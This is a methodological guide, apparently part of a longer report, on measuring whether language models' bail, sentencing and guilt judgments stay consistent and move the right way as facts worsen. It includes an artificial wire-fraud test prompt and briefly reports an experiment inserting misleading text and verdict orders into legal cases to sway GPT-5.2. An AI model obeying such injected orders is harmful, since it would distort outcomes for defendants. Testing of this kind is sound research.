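Each version should go to the model in a new conversation, with the same instructions and settings and with memory of earlier conversations turned off. If both versions appear in the same conversation, the model can adjust its second answer to fit its first, and the purpose of the test becomes obvious because the two defendants differ only by one felony. Separate conversations also match how a court would use the model, asking about one defendant at a time.

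Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered two related questions more consistently when it considered them together. They asked it to estimate the probability that an event would happen and, separately, that it would not. The two figures should add up to 100%, but they were more than 20 percentage points off for 10.9% of the questions. When the researchers told the model to write out the opposite question first and consider both, this share fell to 2.9%. The improvement did not carry over to other checks, where strong disagreement between answers to reworded versions of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

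Showing the model both versions together is still useful as a separate test. If the model treats the worse record more harshly when the two are presented side by side but not when they are presented separately, it can evidently apply the rule, but not reliably. If it fails even side by side, the problem is more basic than inconsistency.

### Controls

Three controls help show whether the aggravating fact changed the model's judgment: a repeat of the same case, a reworded version, and a version with a legally irrelevant edit of similar length.

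Repeating the identical case measures how much the answer varies by chance. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo the same forecasting question four times and got strongly different answers for 6% of questions, compared with about 30% when they reworded the questions. In the tests by Cho and colleagues, the output changed in 10% of cases when the input stayed the same, in 11% when a program added an irrelevant sentence, and in 17% when a language model paraphrased the text. The mix of tasks differed slightly between these conditions, and some of the counted changes were not real, because software judged whether two free-text answers meant the same thing and sometimes got it wrong. All these models are now old, so the figures are a reason to run controls, not an estimate for current systems.

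A reworded case shows whether the phrasing matters. It should describe the same record in different words, and someone should check that it does.

The legally neutral edit is the hardest to choose. Chen and colleagues list wealth and education among the facts that should not change a judgment, but a judge deciding bail might reasonably think that a wealthy defendant could flee more easily. A neutral fact therefore needs the same legal scrutiny as an aggravating one. The neutral edit should also resemble the legally relevant one in length and form, in case the model reacts to longer descriptions or bigger numbers. Wang and colleagues took a related precaution in a second set of cases, shortening some descriptions but keeping enough evidence to support the charge, so that a model that treats a short description as weak evidence will get those cases wrong.

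### A complete example

This example tests whether earlier convictions can shorten a federal sentence. Every version begins with the same instruction:

> You are advising a federal judge. Read the case and decide what total prison sentence, in months, the court should impose. Explain your reasoning, then give one whole number on the last line.

The base case is as follows, and its last sentence is the only part that changes.

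> A 41-year-old man has pleaded guilty in federal court to one count of wire fraud, which carries a maximum of 240 months in prison. In December 2025 he advertised construction equipment online that he did not own. Eleven buyers paid him a total of $180,000, and he has repaid none of it. He acted alone and has given the authorities no information about other crimes. He rents an apartment and works as a delivery driver. He has no earlier convictions.

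The ladder replaces that last sentence:

| Earlier convictions | Wording |
|---|---|
| 0 | He has no earlier convictions. |
| 1 | He has one earlier conviction for shoplifting, from 2024. It brought a sentence of 90 days in jail. |
| 2 | He has two earlier convictions for shoplifting, from 2022 and 2024. Each brought a sentence of 90 days in jail. |
| 5 | He has five earlier convictions for shoplifting, from 2018, 2019, 2021, 2022 and 2024. Each brought a sentence of 90 days in jail. |
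| 10 | He has ten earlier convictions for shoplifting, one from each year from 2016 to 2025. Each brought a sentence of 90 days in jail. |

The case is coherent at every step. The man was an adult throughout, and ten 90-day jail terms add up to about two and a half of the ten years. Each conviction is recent enough to count under the federal guidelines, so the recommended range rises at every step, although the sentence itself only has to rise or stay the same. In all five versions, he enters the same plea, has the same job and home, and gives prosecutors no help.

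The reworded control uses the version with two convictions and changes the last part to "His record shows two convictions for shoplifting, one in 2022 and the other in 2024, and he received 90 days in jail for each." The sentence the model gives should stay the same.

The neutral control keeps "He has no earlier convictions" and adds: "He has been to five professional baseball games, in 2018, 2019, 2021, 2022 and 2024. Each of the games lasted about three hours." This has the same number of words and the same years as the entry for five convictions, but gives the court no reason to change the sentence.

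The tester gives the model each of the seven versions ten times, in 70 separate conversations and in random order. The repeated answers to each version also serve as the identical-case control. If the typical sentence gets shorter when the number of convictions rises from two to five, the tester checks the other controls before attributing the drop to the convictions. A similar drop in the reworded case would suggest that the model is sensitive to phrasing, and a similar drop when baseball games are added would suggest that it is reacting to the extra text or the list of years. If the typical sentence stays the same in both controls and repeated answers vary little, the added convictions are the likely cause.

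To test bail instead, the tester would describe the man as charged, remove the guilty plea, and ask whether the court should release him before trial. Every version would also need to give him the same history of court attendance.

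## Counting violations and separating them from noise

A test produces a list of answers, 70 in the wire fraud example. The same list can give a violation rate of 1% or 92%, depending on how the tester counts ties and undecided answers. Random variation between answers can also produce violations in a model that puts every pair of cases in the right order.

### Measures for pairs and ladders

As before, f(x) is the severity of the output for the original case and f(x′) for the worse one. The simplest measure is the share of pairs that go the wrong way:

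V = (pairs with f(x) > f(x′)) ÷ (all pairs)

A per-case rate is the share of defendants with at least one such pair, however many pairs each defendant has. Neither rate reflects the size of a reversal, so for sentences and risk scores the tester should also report the mean reversal,

S = mean of max(0, f(x) − f(x′))

in which tied and correct pairs count as zero.

In the ladder from the last section, a model gave 24, 30, 36, 30 and 48 months for 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 earlier convictions. Of the ten pairs, only the drop from 36 to 30 is a violation, so V is 10% and S is 0.6 months. A tester who compared only neighboring steps would find one violation in four pairs, or 25%. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) uses the all-pairs version, in which a perfect order scores 0 and a random order scores about 0.5.

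A rank correlation summarizes the ladder in one number. Spearman's ρ is 1 if the sentences rise at every step and −1 if they fall at every step. For this ladder it is 0.82. In their forecasting tests, Fluri and colleagues converted ρ to a violation score of (1 − ρ)/2, which runs from 0 to 1 and is 0.09 for this ladder. They called a violation strong if it scored above 0.2.

The last measure is the distance to the nearest sequence that never falls. Isotonic regression finds that sequence by replacing neighboring values that are out of order with their average, and repeating until no drops remain. Here it replaces 36 and 30 with 33 and 33, which gives 24, 30, 33, 33 and 48. If g is the corrected sequence and m the number of steps, the distance is

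d = √( Σ (fⱼ − gⱼ)² ÷ m ) = √( (3² + 3²) ÷ 5 ) ≈ 1.9 months

If the fourth sentence had been 35 months instead of 30, V would still be 10%, but d would drop to 0.3 months. For yes/no answers, a simpler distance is the smallest number of answers that must change to put the ladder in order. If a model refuses bail to a man with no record and grants it at all four later steps, four of the ten pairs are violations, but changing one answer fixes them all.

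Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, divide the size of the net change from the first step to the last by the total movement along the way. For the ladder above, that is 24 ÷ 36, or 0.67. Their measure ignores direction because their dilemmas had no correct answer, and they wanted to know only whether a model's answers wavered as the stakes rose. A model that cut the sentence each time a conviction was added would score a perfect 1, so a sentencing test has to keep the sign of the net change.

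### Ties and undecided answers

The sentencing and bail rules discussed so far mostly support a weak order, which allows ties. Other tasks call for a strict order. In *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave language models a cited passage and two claims, one that the passage supported and one that overstated it. If the passage says a drug "may help", a model should rate "may help" as better supported than "will help". The researchers counted a tie as a violation because a model that scores both claims equally has missed the overstatement. They also counted a pair as a violation if the model refused to answer or gave an unreadable reply.

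By this measure, four models failed on 47.2% of pairs when asked an ordinary question about support, and on 24.5% when told to consider how strong a claim the passage justified. These rates combine reversals with ties, so they are a poor guide to how often a model scored the overstated claim higher. A check that only looks for a citation gives both claims the same score every time, so its violation rate is 100%. The rate would be zero if ties didn't count as violations.

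To see how much the rule matters, take an invented bail test of 100 pairs:

| Original case | Worse case: release | Worse case: undecided | Worse case: refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 20 | 3 | 8 |
| Undecided | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 1 | 4 | 60 |

The same answers give four different violation rates:

| Rule | Violations | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ties pass, and "undecided" ranks between release and refusal | 6 of 100 | 6% |
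| Ties pass, and "undecided" counts as refusal | 2 of 100 | 2% |
| Ties pass, and the tester drops pairs with an undecided answer | 1 of 89 | 1.1% |
| Ties and undecided answers both fail | 92 of 100 | 92% |

The first rule suits a system that sends undecided cases to a judge for a full hearing. The second makes more sense if the defendant stays in jail until that hearing. Dropping undecided answers is hard to defend, because a model could then lower its error count by declining to answer the difficult cases. In the GPT-3.5-turbo experiment, dropping them would have cut the count from 78 suspects to about 10.

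Newer models can be undecided far more often than that. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 chose "conditional" over "valid" or "invalid" for 92% of the items in a test of causal reasoning. If a model were undecided that often about bail, at most 8% of pairs could have two definite answers, and the result would depend almost entirely on the rule for counting undecided answers.

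### False violations from random answers

Suppose that a model releases a defendant 30% of the time, and 25% of the time when his record has an extra felony. The order is right. But if the tester asks once about each version, the model will refuse the original and release the worse one in

0.70 × 0.25 = 17.5%

of pairs. Each of these looks like a violation, although the felony lowered the man's chance of release. The answers change in the right direction in 0.30 × 0.75 = 22.5% of pairs and match in the other 60%.

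If the tester asks 25 times about each version and takes the majority, the original has a 1.75% chance of getting at least 13 releases, and the worse version has a 0.34% chance. The share of false violations falls to 0.9825 × 0.0034, or about 0.3%.

Voting does not always help this much, and it can hide a real fault:

| Release rate, original | Release rate, worse | True order | Violations, one answer each | Violations, majority of 25 |
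|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25% | Right | 17.5% | 0.3% |
| 52% | 48% | Right | 23.0% | 17.6% |
| 10% | 40% | Wrong | 36.0% | 15.4% |

In the second row, both rates are so close to 50% that even 25 answers often give the wrong majority. In the third row, the extra felony quadruples the man's chance of release, but the majority answer is usually to refuse release in both versions, so comparing majority answers fails to detect the reversal most of the time.

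Comparing the shares of releases directly is worse unless the comparison allows for chance, even though it uses all 50 answers. For the defendant in the first row, the version with worse facts gets more releases than the original in about 29% of tests, because two counts out of 25 are rarely equal and random differences can go either way.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, therefore ignore reversals that are small enough to be noise. In bail terms, let p be the release rate for the original and q the rate for the worse version. If q is no higher than p, the pair passes. Otherwise the size of the violation is

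v = (q − p) ÷ √( p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + 0.001 )

and it counts only if v is above 0.129. A rise from 25% to 30% gives 0.08 and passes, while a rise from 25% to 35% gives 0.16 and fails. The formula is stricter near 0 and 1, where random variation is smaller, so a rise from 1% to 4% also fails.

The threshold is 2.58 × 0.05. The 0.05 corresponds to estimating each probability from 400 samples; the researchers chose it as a reasonable tolerance and did not measure it on any model. With 25 yes/no answers per version, the same reasoning gives a threshold of 0.516. If the model released the original defendant six times in 25, it would have to release the defendant with worse facts 15 times for the pair to count as a violation.

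Noise also adds up across the steps of a ladder. Libert and colleagues calculate how much back-and-forth movement chance alone would produce and correct for it. By their formula, a model with a true release rate of 50% at each of five steps would still show about 8 percentage points of back-and-forth movement with 500 answers per step, and about 34 points with 25.

### Many defendants or many repeats

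Proving that the model treats one particular defendant in the right order can take a great many answers. To detect a drop from 30% to 25% with the usual statistical standards, a tester would need about 1,250 answers per version. Across many defendants it is much cheaper, because the noise cancels. Changes in the right direction minus changes in the wrong direction equal

p(1 − q) − q(1 − p) = p − q

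which is 22.5% − 17.5% = 5% in the example. With 1,000 such defendants and one answer per version, the tester would find a difference of 5 percentage points, give or take 4. The average can conceal a minority of defendants for whom the order is reversed, so a sensible plan is to ask once or twice about many defendants and then ask many more times about the suspicious pairs. According to *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), measurements of how a model's answers vary can guide the split between new items and repeats.

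Repeating only the pairs that failed will make the overall rate too low, because it removes failures that happened by chance but keeps passes that happened by chance. When Cho and colleagues reran their failed tests, 62% failed in at least six of the ten runs, and 28% in all ten. They could not afford to rerun the tests that had passed, some of which would presumably have failed on another try.

Noise varies so much between tasks that a tester has to measure it each time. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether other models had admitted leaving work unfinished, and a single verdict matched the majority of eight 97.7% of the time. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), researchers asked 19 model configurations for moral ratings ten times each, and the most common rating typically made up only 63% to 84% of the answers, depending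 on the question. Zheng and colleagues warn that metamorphic tests of language models often rely on one or a few runs, and call for repeated runs and significance tests.

### When a defendant gets only one answer

A court that used a language model might well ask it only once per defendant. In that case, 17.5% is the actual rate at which, in a pair of such cases, the man with the longer record would go free while the other stayed in jail. Fluri and colleagues write that a model should not be trusted when the stakes are high if randomness alone often makes it inconsistent.

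But the fault there is arbitrariness, not a bias in favor of felons. Two defendants with identical records, each with a 30% chance of release, would get different answers 42% of the time. In half of those cases, or 21% of the time, the first defendant would be detained and the second released. That is higher than the 17.5% for the pair with the extra felony. Making the model more stable would therefore help the defendant who lost out, while retraining it to give felonies more weight would not.

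Courts do not tolerate this kind of randomness in judges. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) describes a Virginia judge who decided a custody dispute by tossing a coin and was removed from the bench. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked three 2024 models 500 questions from split appeals court decisions, repeating each question 20 times at temperature 0. Claude 3.5 gave both possible answers on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert who read pairs of opposite answers found no unsound analysis, only differences in how the models had weighed the arguments. All three models are now old, and judges had disagreed on these questions, so the rates would probably be lower for routine bail cases.

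Averages can also look fair while individual answers are unstable. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) tested how models decided whether complaints deserved money when each complaint was written in different styles. The rates for different social groups differed by at most half a percentage point. But GPT-4o-mini decided two versions of the same complaint differently 3.8% of the time, and GPT-5-mini did so 6.3% of the time.

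The number of answers per case should match how the court would use the system. If the court would ask once, defendants face the violation rate for single answers, and repeating the question shows how much of that rate is due to chance. If the court would take a vote across 25 answers, the tester should count violations in the results of that vote.

### Confidence intervals and many variants per case

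The 78 inconsistent suspects in 1,560 are 5.0%, but another sample of suspects would have given a slightly different figure. A standard 95% range, the Wilson interval, is

( r + z²/2n ± z√( r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n² ) ) ÷ ( 1 + z²/n )

where r is the observed rate, n is the number of suspects and z is 1.96.

| Result | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 78 of 1,560 inconsistent suspects | 5.0% | 4.0% to 6.2% |
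| 10 of 1,560 outright flips | 0.64% | 0.35% to 1.2% |

The second interval is narrower in percentage points but much wider relative to the rate, since its upper end is more than three times its lower end. Even a test with no violations among 1,560 suspects could not rule out a true rate of nearly 0.2%.

These intervals account only for random variation in which suspects were sampled, not for changes in wording, temperature or model version, which can have a much larger effect. Raising the temperature to 0.5 reduced the 5.0% rate to 1.35%, well outside its interval.

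A per-case rate like the 5.0% also rises with the number of altered versions. If each version goes wrong independently with probability r, the chance of at least one violation in k versions is

1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

If each version independently has a 1% chance (r) of going wrong, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 4.9% for five versions (the number that could go wrong for each suspect in the bail experiment) and 18% for 20.

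Noise makes the inflation much worse. The defendant with a 30% chance of release might have five worse versions with a 25% chance each and five better ones with a 35% chance each. The model's release probabilities would then be in the right order, but with one answer per version, the bail experiment's scoring rule would still count the model as inconsistent 83% of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo's rate was 5%, so its answers about most suspects must have been far steadier than this.

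A rate per pair avoids the inflation but needs a different interval, because pairs that share a defendant are not independent. If all ten pairs for each defendant gave the same result, 15,600 pairs would contain no more information than 1,560, and an interval that treated them as independent would be about 3.2 times too narrow. The effect can be that large in practice. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing model evaluations, cites work by Miller in which standard errors more than tripled after allowing for repeated sampling of the same item. The tester can account for this dependence by resampling defendants, with all their pairs, instead of single pairs.

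### Models that always give the same answer

A model that refuses bail to everyone passes any test that only requires its judgments never to become more lenient as the facts get worse. A low violation rate can therefore come from good judgment or from ignoring the facts. A rank correlation doesn't help when the model gives the same answer in every case, because identical answers can't be ranked.

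Responsiveness distinguishes the two. Cheon and colleagues define it as the probability that a permitted change to a case produces a chosen output. For bail, the tester could take a defendant whom the model releases, add aggravating facts, and record the share of edited versions in which the model refuses bail. For sentences, the tester should also report how many months an aggravating fact adds on average.

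If no edit changes the answer, the tester can still put a limit on the true responsiveness. To claim with error probability α that it is below τ, the number of edits must satisfy

n > log α ÷ log(1 − τ)

With α and τ both at 5%, n is 59. If 59 randomly chosen edits all leave the answer unchanged, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 20 permitted edits would change it. Lowering τ to 1% raises n to 299.

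Two models with the same violation rate can differ greatly in how often their changed answers move in the right direction. Suppose both move the wrong way on 1% of pairs. If one model changes its answer on 2% of pairs, half of its changes are wrong, which is no better than chance. If the other changes its answer on 20% of pairs, 19 out of 20 changes are right. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports a similar measure for models that label text as safe or unsafe. When the safety policy became more lenient, every changed label moved in the expected direction.

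Random answers can make a model look responsive when it isn't. In the 30% and 25% example, the answer changes on 40% of pairs, but it changes on 42% when the tester repeats the original case. Only the 5-point drop in the release rate suggests that the felony matters. For this reason, *JudgeSense* (2026), which tests whether models give the same verdict when a request is reworded, recommends comparing each model's results with how often it agrees with itself on exact repeats.

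Libert and colleagues met the same problem with nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which newer versions have since replaced. Monotonicity was generally high, falling below 0.9 in only five of 27 combinations of model and scenario. But in a scenario about disclosing a company's data policy, six of the nine models chose each option about half the time, whatever the stakes. Monotonicity doesn't catch this because a flat rate never reverses, so the researchers use a second score, decisiveness, which is 1 when a model always gives the same answer to the same case and 0 when it is split evenly. Decisiveness would be about 0.2 for the defendant with release rates of 30% and 25%. A model that refuses everyone also scores 1, so decisiveness can't replace responsiveness.

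### What a published rate must state

Missing details can make a rate impossible to interpret. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, report how often probability estimates move against the evidence as it accumulates, but their definition leaves it unclear whether two equal estimates count as a reversal. Before anyone compares two violation rates, both studies should state:

- what they counted (neighboring pairs, all pairs or defendants with at least one violation), and how many altered versions each defendant had
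- whether ties passed, and what happened to undecided, refused and unreadable answers
- the raw counts for every combination of original and altered answer, so that readers can apply a different rule
- the exact model version, date, prompt and temperature
- how many answers they collected per version, and whether they used one answer, a majority or an average
- how often the answer changed when they repeated the identical case
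- the smallest reversal they counted, and the average size of the reversals if the output was a sentence or score
- a confidence interval that treats all the pairs from one defendant as a group
- whether they chose the cases at random or searched for likely failures, and what share of the edits a person checked
- how often the output moved in the right direction, counting only cases in which it had room to move

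## Direction errors in sentences, guilt ratings and probability estimates

No one appears to have published a rerun of the 2023 bail test on models from 2025 or 2026, or a direct test of whether the sentences these models impose move in the right direction when the facts get worse. Researchers have run tests close to a monotonicity check, asking newer models for other legal answers and for probabilities while changing the facts. The reported error rates range from zero to about a third, and much of that spread comes from differences in what each test counted.

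### Statutes and sentences in Chinese criminal cases

The largest of these tests uses the 8,000 case pairs that Chen and colleagues wrote for *Which Changes Matter?*. Each pair contains a short criminal case, an edited copy, and the articles of China's Criminal Law that should apply to each version. In one bribery case, the edits add a middleman, a benefit and a voluntary surrender, and the list of correct articles grows to include Article 67, which allows leniency for surrender. Two of these three changes concern the offense itself, so it would be hard to say which way the sentence should move.

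The models answered with lists of articles. The researchers tested GPT-5.2 on its own, with instructions for legal reasoning, and with worked examples. They also tested their own system, LexGuard, which combines GPT-5.2 with a logic program. A perfect score is 1.

| Measure | GPT-5.2 | With reasoning instructions | With worked examples | LexGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average match with the correct articles | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
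| Change alignment | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| List exactly right | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The paper defines change alignment in two ways. The formula in the main text gives credit for any change of answer, even one in the wrong direction. The appendix defines it as the average score against the correct articles, for pairs in which those articles should change. If an edit turns the defendant into a recidivist and the model responds by adding the article on surrender, only the main-text formula would count this as a success. The description of the experiment fits the appendix definition better, since the researchers compared each answer with the correct articles for the edited case.

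Neither definition takes sentence length into account. A model could correctly list Article 65, which requires heavier punishment for recidivists, and still shorten the sentence by six months. So GPT-5.2's score of 0.74 doesn't mean its sentences moved in the wrong direction on the other 26% of pairs. The number of pairs that tested recidivism or surrender is also unclear. The breakdown of LexGuard's results by type of edit covers only 296 cases, 49 of which involve the general provisions, the part of the code that contains both rules.

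Another experiment in the paper shows that models can change their answers even when the facts stay the same. The researchers added misleading text to real cases, such as a made-up legal authority or an order to reach a particular verdict. GPT-5.2 kept its answer in only 5.7% of pairs, and LexGuard in 26.0%. These were deliberate attacks, so harmless edits would presumably change the answers much less often. But a model whose answers change this easily could score well on the formula without understanding which facts matter.

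Chen and colleagues also had models propose sentences in real cases and compared them with the sentences the courts had imposed. On one dataset, the root-mean-square error (a typical error that gives extra weight to large misses) was 14.5 months for GPT-5.2 and 12.7 for LexGuard. Under China's guidelines, recidivism adds 4 to 14 months to a 36-month benchmark, so the typical error was about as large as the biggest increase for recidivism. Even with errors this large, the models might rarely get the direction wrong. A model that is always a year too harsh can still add time for recidivism, because the same error affects the case with and without it. Checking the direction would require the models' sentences for both versions of a case, which the paper doesn't report.

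### How LexGuard encodes aggravation and mitigation

LexGuard divides the work between language models and a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. The researchers first used language models to translate the statutes into logical rules. For each case, one GPT-5.2 agent reads the file as a prosecutor and another as a defense lawyer, and each lists the relevant facts and the articles that might apply. The solver keeps the articles whose conditions the facts satisfy.

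Each applicable clause gives a range of months, from L to U. Every aggravating fact g raises the bottom of the range by some amount, and every mitigating fact m lowers the top:

L′ = L + Σ Δ(g)

U′ = U − Σ Δ(m)

In an invented example, the sentencing range is 36 to 120 months. If recidivism raises the bottom by 12 months, the range becomes 48 to 120, and if surrender instead lowers the top by 24 months, it becomes 36 to 96. An aggravating fact can never lower either end, so the range satisfies the weak order.

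The sentence might not increase, because LexGuard can choose any number in the range. It could give a first offender 80 months and an otherwise identical recidivist 60, and the solver would accept both. The solver forces an increase only when the first offender's sentence is below the recidivist's minimum of 48. Always choosing the middle of the range would fix this, at least in the example. The first offender would get 78 months, the recidivist 84, and a first offender who surrendered 66.

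The two ends can also cross if a case has many facts of both kinds. The solver then rejects that reading of the statute. If the next reading it accepts is more lenient, adding an aggravating fact shortens the sentence.

The facts that reach the solver can be wrong too. The paper's worked example is a man who sold two grams of methamphetamine. The case description says that police arrested him and he confessed, and it mentions earlier administrative detentions and compulsory drug treatment but no earlier conviction. Both agents nevertheless recorded that he had turned himself in and had prior convictions. The solver reasoned correctly from these unsupported facts, applying the articles on recidivism and surrender, and the system sentenced him to two years. In a monotonicity check, an agent that invented a surrender only in the worse version of a case could cause a violation even if the solver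 followed every rule.

### Guilt ratings and the order of the evidence

Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 six simplified criminal cases from Polish courts. Each case began with the charge, followed by one passage that suggested guilt and one that suggested innocence. The models rated the probability of guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). The researchers varied which passage came first. They also varied whether the model gave one rating at the end or an extra one after the first passage. Each model went through 720 trials, every one in a new session. In an earlier experiment, judges, prosecutors, defense lawyers and people without legal training had rated the same cases. These are the average final ratings:

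| | Innocence last, one rating | Innocence last, two ratings | Guilt last, one rating | Guilt last, two ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 4.24 | 4.77 | 6.04 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.79 | 4.75 | 5.02 | 5.35 |
| People | 4.54 | 4.00 | 5.38 | 5.77 |

The evidence is the same in all four columns, so the ratings should be too, but both models and the human participants rated guilt higher when the incriminating passage came last. With a single rating, the difference was 1.23 points for GPT-4o, 0.84 for people and 0.23 for GPT-5.2. The mix of cases varied slightly between columns, which matters for a difference as small as GPT-5.2's, but that difference remained statistically clear after the researchers adjusted for the case.

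The extra rating also pushed people's final ratings further toward whichever passage they had read last. It raised GPT-4o's final rating in both orders, by 0.70 and 1.27 points. It affected GPT-5.2 mainly when the incriminating passage came last, raising the final rating by 0.33 points.

Changing the instructions did not reliably reduce the order effect. Telling GPT-4o to take its time and reason carefully reduced the effect by 0.32 points, but telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its answer increased it by 0.39 points. Both models still showed the effect under every prompt tested.

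This is an invariance test, so it can't show what happens when the evidence gets worse. But it matters for monotonicity checks that add facts one at a time, because a fact's position can change how much it counts. Testers tend to put the new fact at the end. In the wire fraud example, the convictions are in the last sentence, and in the 2023 bail prompt the defendant's record came just before the question. If a model gives extra weight to whatever comes last, the test measures the added fact where it has the most influence. The same conviction might have less effect on page 4 of a long file. A tester should keep the fact in the same place in both versions of a pair, then repeat the test with the fact somewhere else.

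A change in order can also create a false violation. Suppose a language model rewrites a case to add an aggravating fact and also moves the evidence of innocence from the beginning to the end. On these figures, the move alone could lower GPT-4o's rating by more than a point. If the new fact raises the rating by only half a point, the worse case would get the lower rating.

If a tester adds facts within one conversation and asks for a rating after each, the earlier ratings can affect the later ones. When the evidence of innocence came last, GPT-4o's final rating was 4.24 if it had already given a rating and 3.54 if it had not. The effect of the extra question could outweigh that of a slightly mitigating fact, so the rating could go up. Bessis and colleagues suggest that the model may anchor on its own earlier answer, but they did not test this, for instance by putting an unrelated question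 in the middle. Starting a new conversation for each version avoids the problem. But if a court would itself ask for a preliminary assessment and update it later, the tester should copy that procedure.

### Forecasts for successive years

Besides the bail experiment, Fluri and colleagues tested monotonicity with 50 forecasting questions about quantities that can move in only one direction over time. For instance, the number of people who have climbed Mount Everest can't fall, and the men's 100-meter world record can't get slower. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 forecast each quantity for five different years.

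GPT-3.5-turbo had strong violations on 42.0% of the questions (21 of 50) and GPT-4 on 16.0% (8 of 50). With so few questions, the 95% intervals are wide, at 29% to 56% for GPT-3.5-turbo and 8% to 29% for GPT-4. GPT-4 was probably better, but how much better is uncertain. The difference was much smaller on the paper's most complex check, which tested whether four related probabilities obeyed Bayes' rule. The rates of strong violations there were 68.6% for GPT-3.5-turbo and 58.8% for GPT-4.

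Under the violation score described earlier, a series is a strong violation of monotonicity only if the rank correlation ρ between the forecasts and the years is below 0.6, so the forecasts have to be badly out of order. Suppose a model forecasts totals of 120, 100, 140, 130 and 150. The total falls twice, which is impossible, but ρ is 0.8 and the score is only 0.1, so the series isn't counted as a strong violation. The score can also penalize forecasts that contain no error. If a model expects a record to stand until 2036 and fall by 2040, the four tied forecasts produce a score of 0.15.

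### Graded evidence and the conjunction rule

OptimismBench, a benchmark by Cho and Koshiyama, mainly measures whether language models overestimate the chance of good outcomes. It also includes a monotonicity test in which the evidence for an outcome gets stronger or weaker over four steps, and the model's probability should move with it. A second test uses the conjunction rule. Two things can't be more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all, so P(A) must be at least P(A and B). These are the error rates in English:

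| Model | Reversals with graded evidence | Conjunction errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 27.8% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29.2% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.3% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 0% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 33.3% | 0% |

The paper gives a range of 27% to 47% for reversals, but the 47% comes from Gemini Flash 3 in Japanese.

Cho and Koshiyama think that training after the initial stage fixes single-step rules, such as conjunction, more easily than reasoning across several steps. That may be right, but the tests also differ in other ways that could explain the results. The conjunction rule is a matter of logic, while the expected direction in the evidence test depends on someone's judgment of which description is stronger evidence, and in some cases a different ranking could be reasonable. Equal probabilities also satisfy the conjunction rule. If the evidence test counts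 equal estimates as reversals, a model that tends to give round figures will often fail it without moving in the wrong direction.

Large and small models from three companies all have reversal rates between 27.8% and 33.3%. The test's 96 items would form 24 ladders of four steps, with 72 pairs of neighboring steps, which matches the number of pairs listed in the appendix. A rate of 33.3% would then be 24 reversals, or an average of one per ladder. Such similar rates across different models may be partly due to the items, for example if many ladders have a step that is ambiguous or too small to matter. In another part of the study, where the evidence was clear, GPT-5.4 and a Claude Sonnet model moved in the right direction on average. Adding a single sentence of good news raised their estimates by an average of 13 to 15 percentage points, and adding a sentence of bad news lowered them by an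 average of 7 to 10.

An older study shows how much the treatment of ties could matter. In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) asked models from 2024 for the probability of a claim and of a more specific version of it. They required the specific claim to get a strictly lower probability, which is nearly the same rule as conjunction except that a tie counts as an error. GPT-4o failed on 34% of 100 pairs. The failure rate fell to 24% when they instead averaged the numbers the model could have answered with, weighted by the probability it gave each one. This average can reveal small differences that round answers hide, so some of the original failures may have been ties. The comparison can't show how much of the improvement to 0% for Claude Opus 4.6 is due to the newer model and how much to the more lenient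 rule.

### Why 16% and 33% are not comparable

GPT-4's 16.0% in 2023 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's 33.3% in 2026 seem to measure different things, so the higher figure doesn't show that newer models have become less consistent. The first is the share of questions on which five forecasts were badly out of order. The second is apparently the share of neighboring pairs that were reversed, with no allowance for small reversals. If a model answered every question with a series like 120, 100, 140, 130 and 150, half of its neighboring pairs would be reversed, so its error rate would be 50% if researchers counted pairs and 0% if they counted strong violations.

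The tasks also differ. A running total of climbers can't decrease, so every reversal in those forecasts is a mistake, whereas lowering a probability after slightly better evidence is a mistake only if the evidence really was better. A fair comparison would require giving both models the same questions and scoring their answers in the same way.

### How far these results carry over to bail

Recent models seem to treat a longer record as worse for the defendant on average. *From Arraignment to Resolution* trained a model on court records and then raised the number of prior cases. The model became less likely to predict release without bail and more likely to predict custody. The number of prior cases affected the predictions more than age did, but the average shift was only 0.0032, about a third of a percentage point. With an average that small, the predictions for many defendants could have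 moved the wrong way.

Lowe and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare defendants' chances of reoffending, and its judgments followed criminal history more closely than any other fact. But criminal history did not predict reoffending in that group, so the model's predictions would have been of little use even if it had passed a monotonicity check.

Some evidence covers mitigating facts too. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), language models played jurors and rated the severity of a case after reading the defendant's statement. DeepSeek models often cited remorse and then lowered their ratings, which is the expected direction. But the simulated jurors also sometimes became more lenient when the defendant's background resembled their own, which should make no difference.

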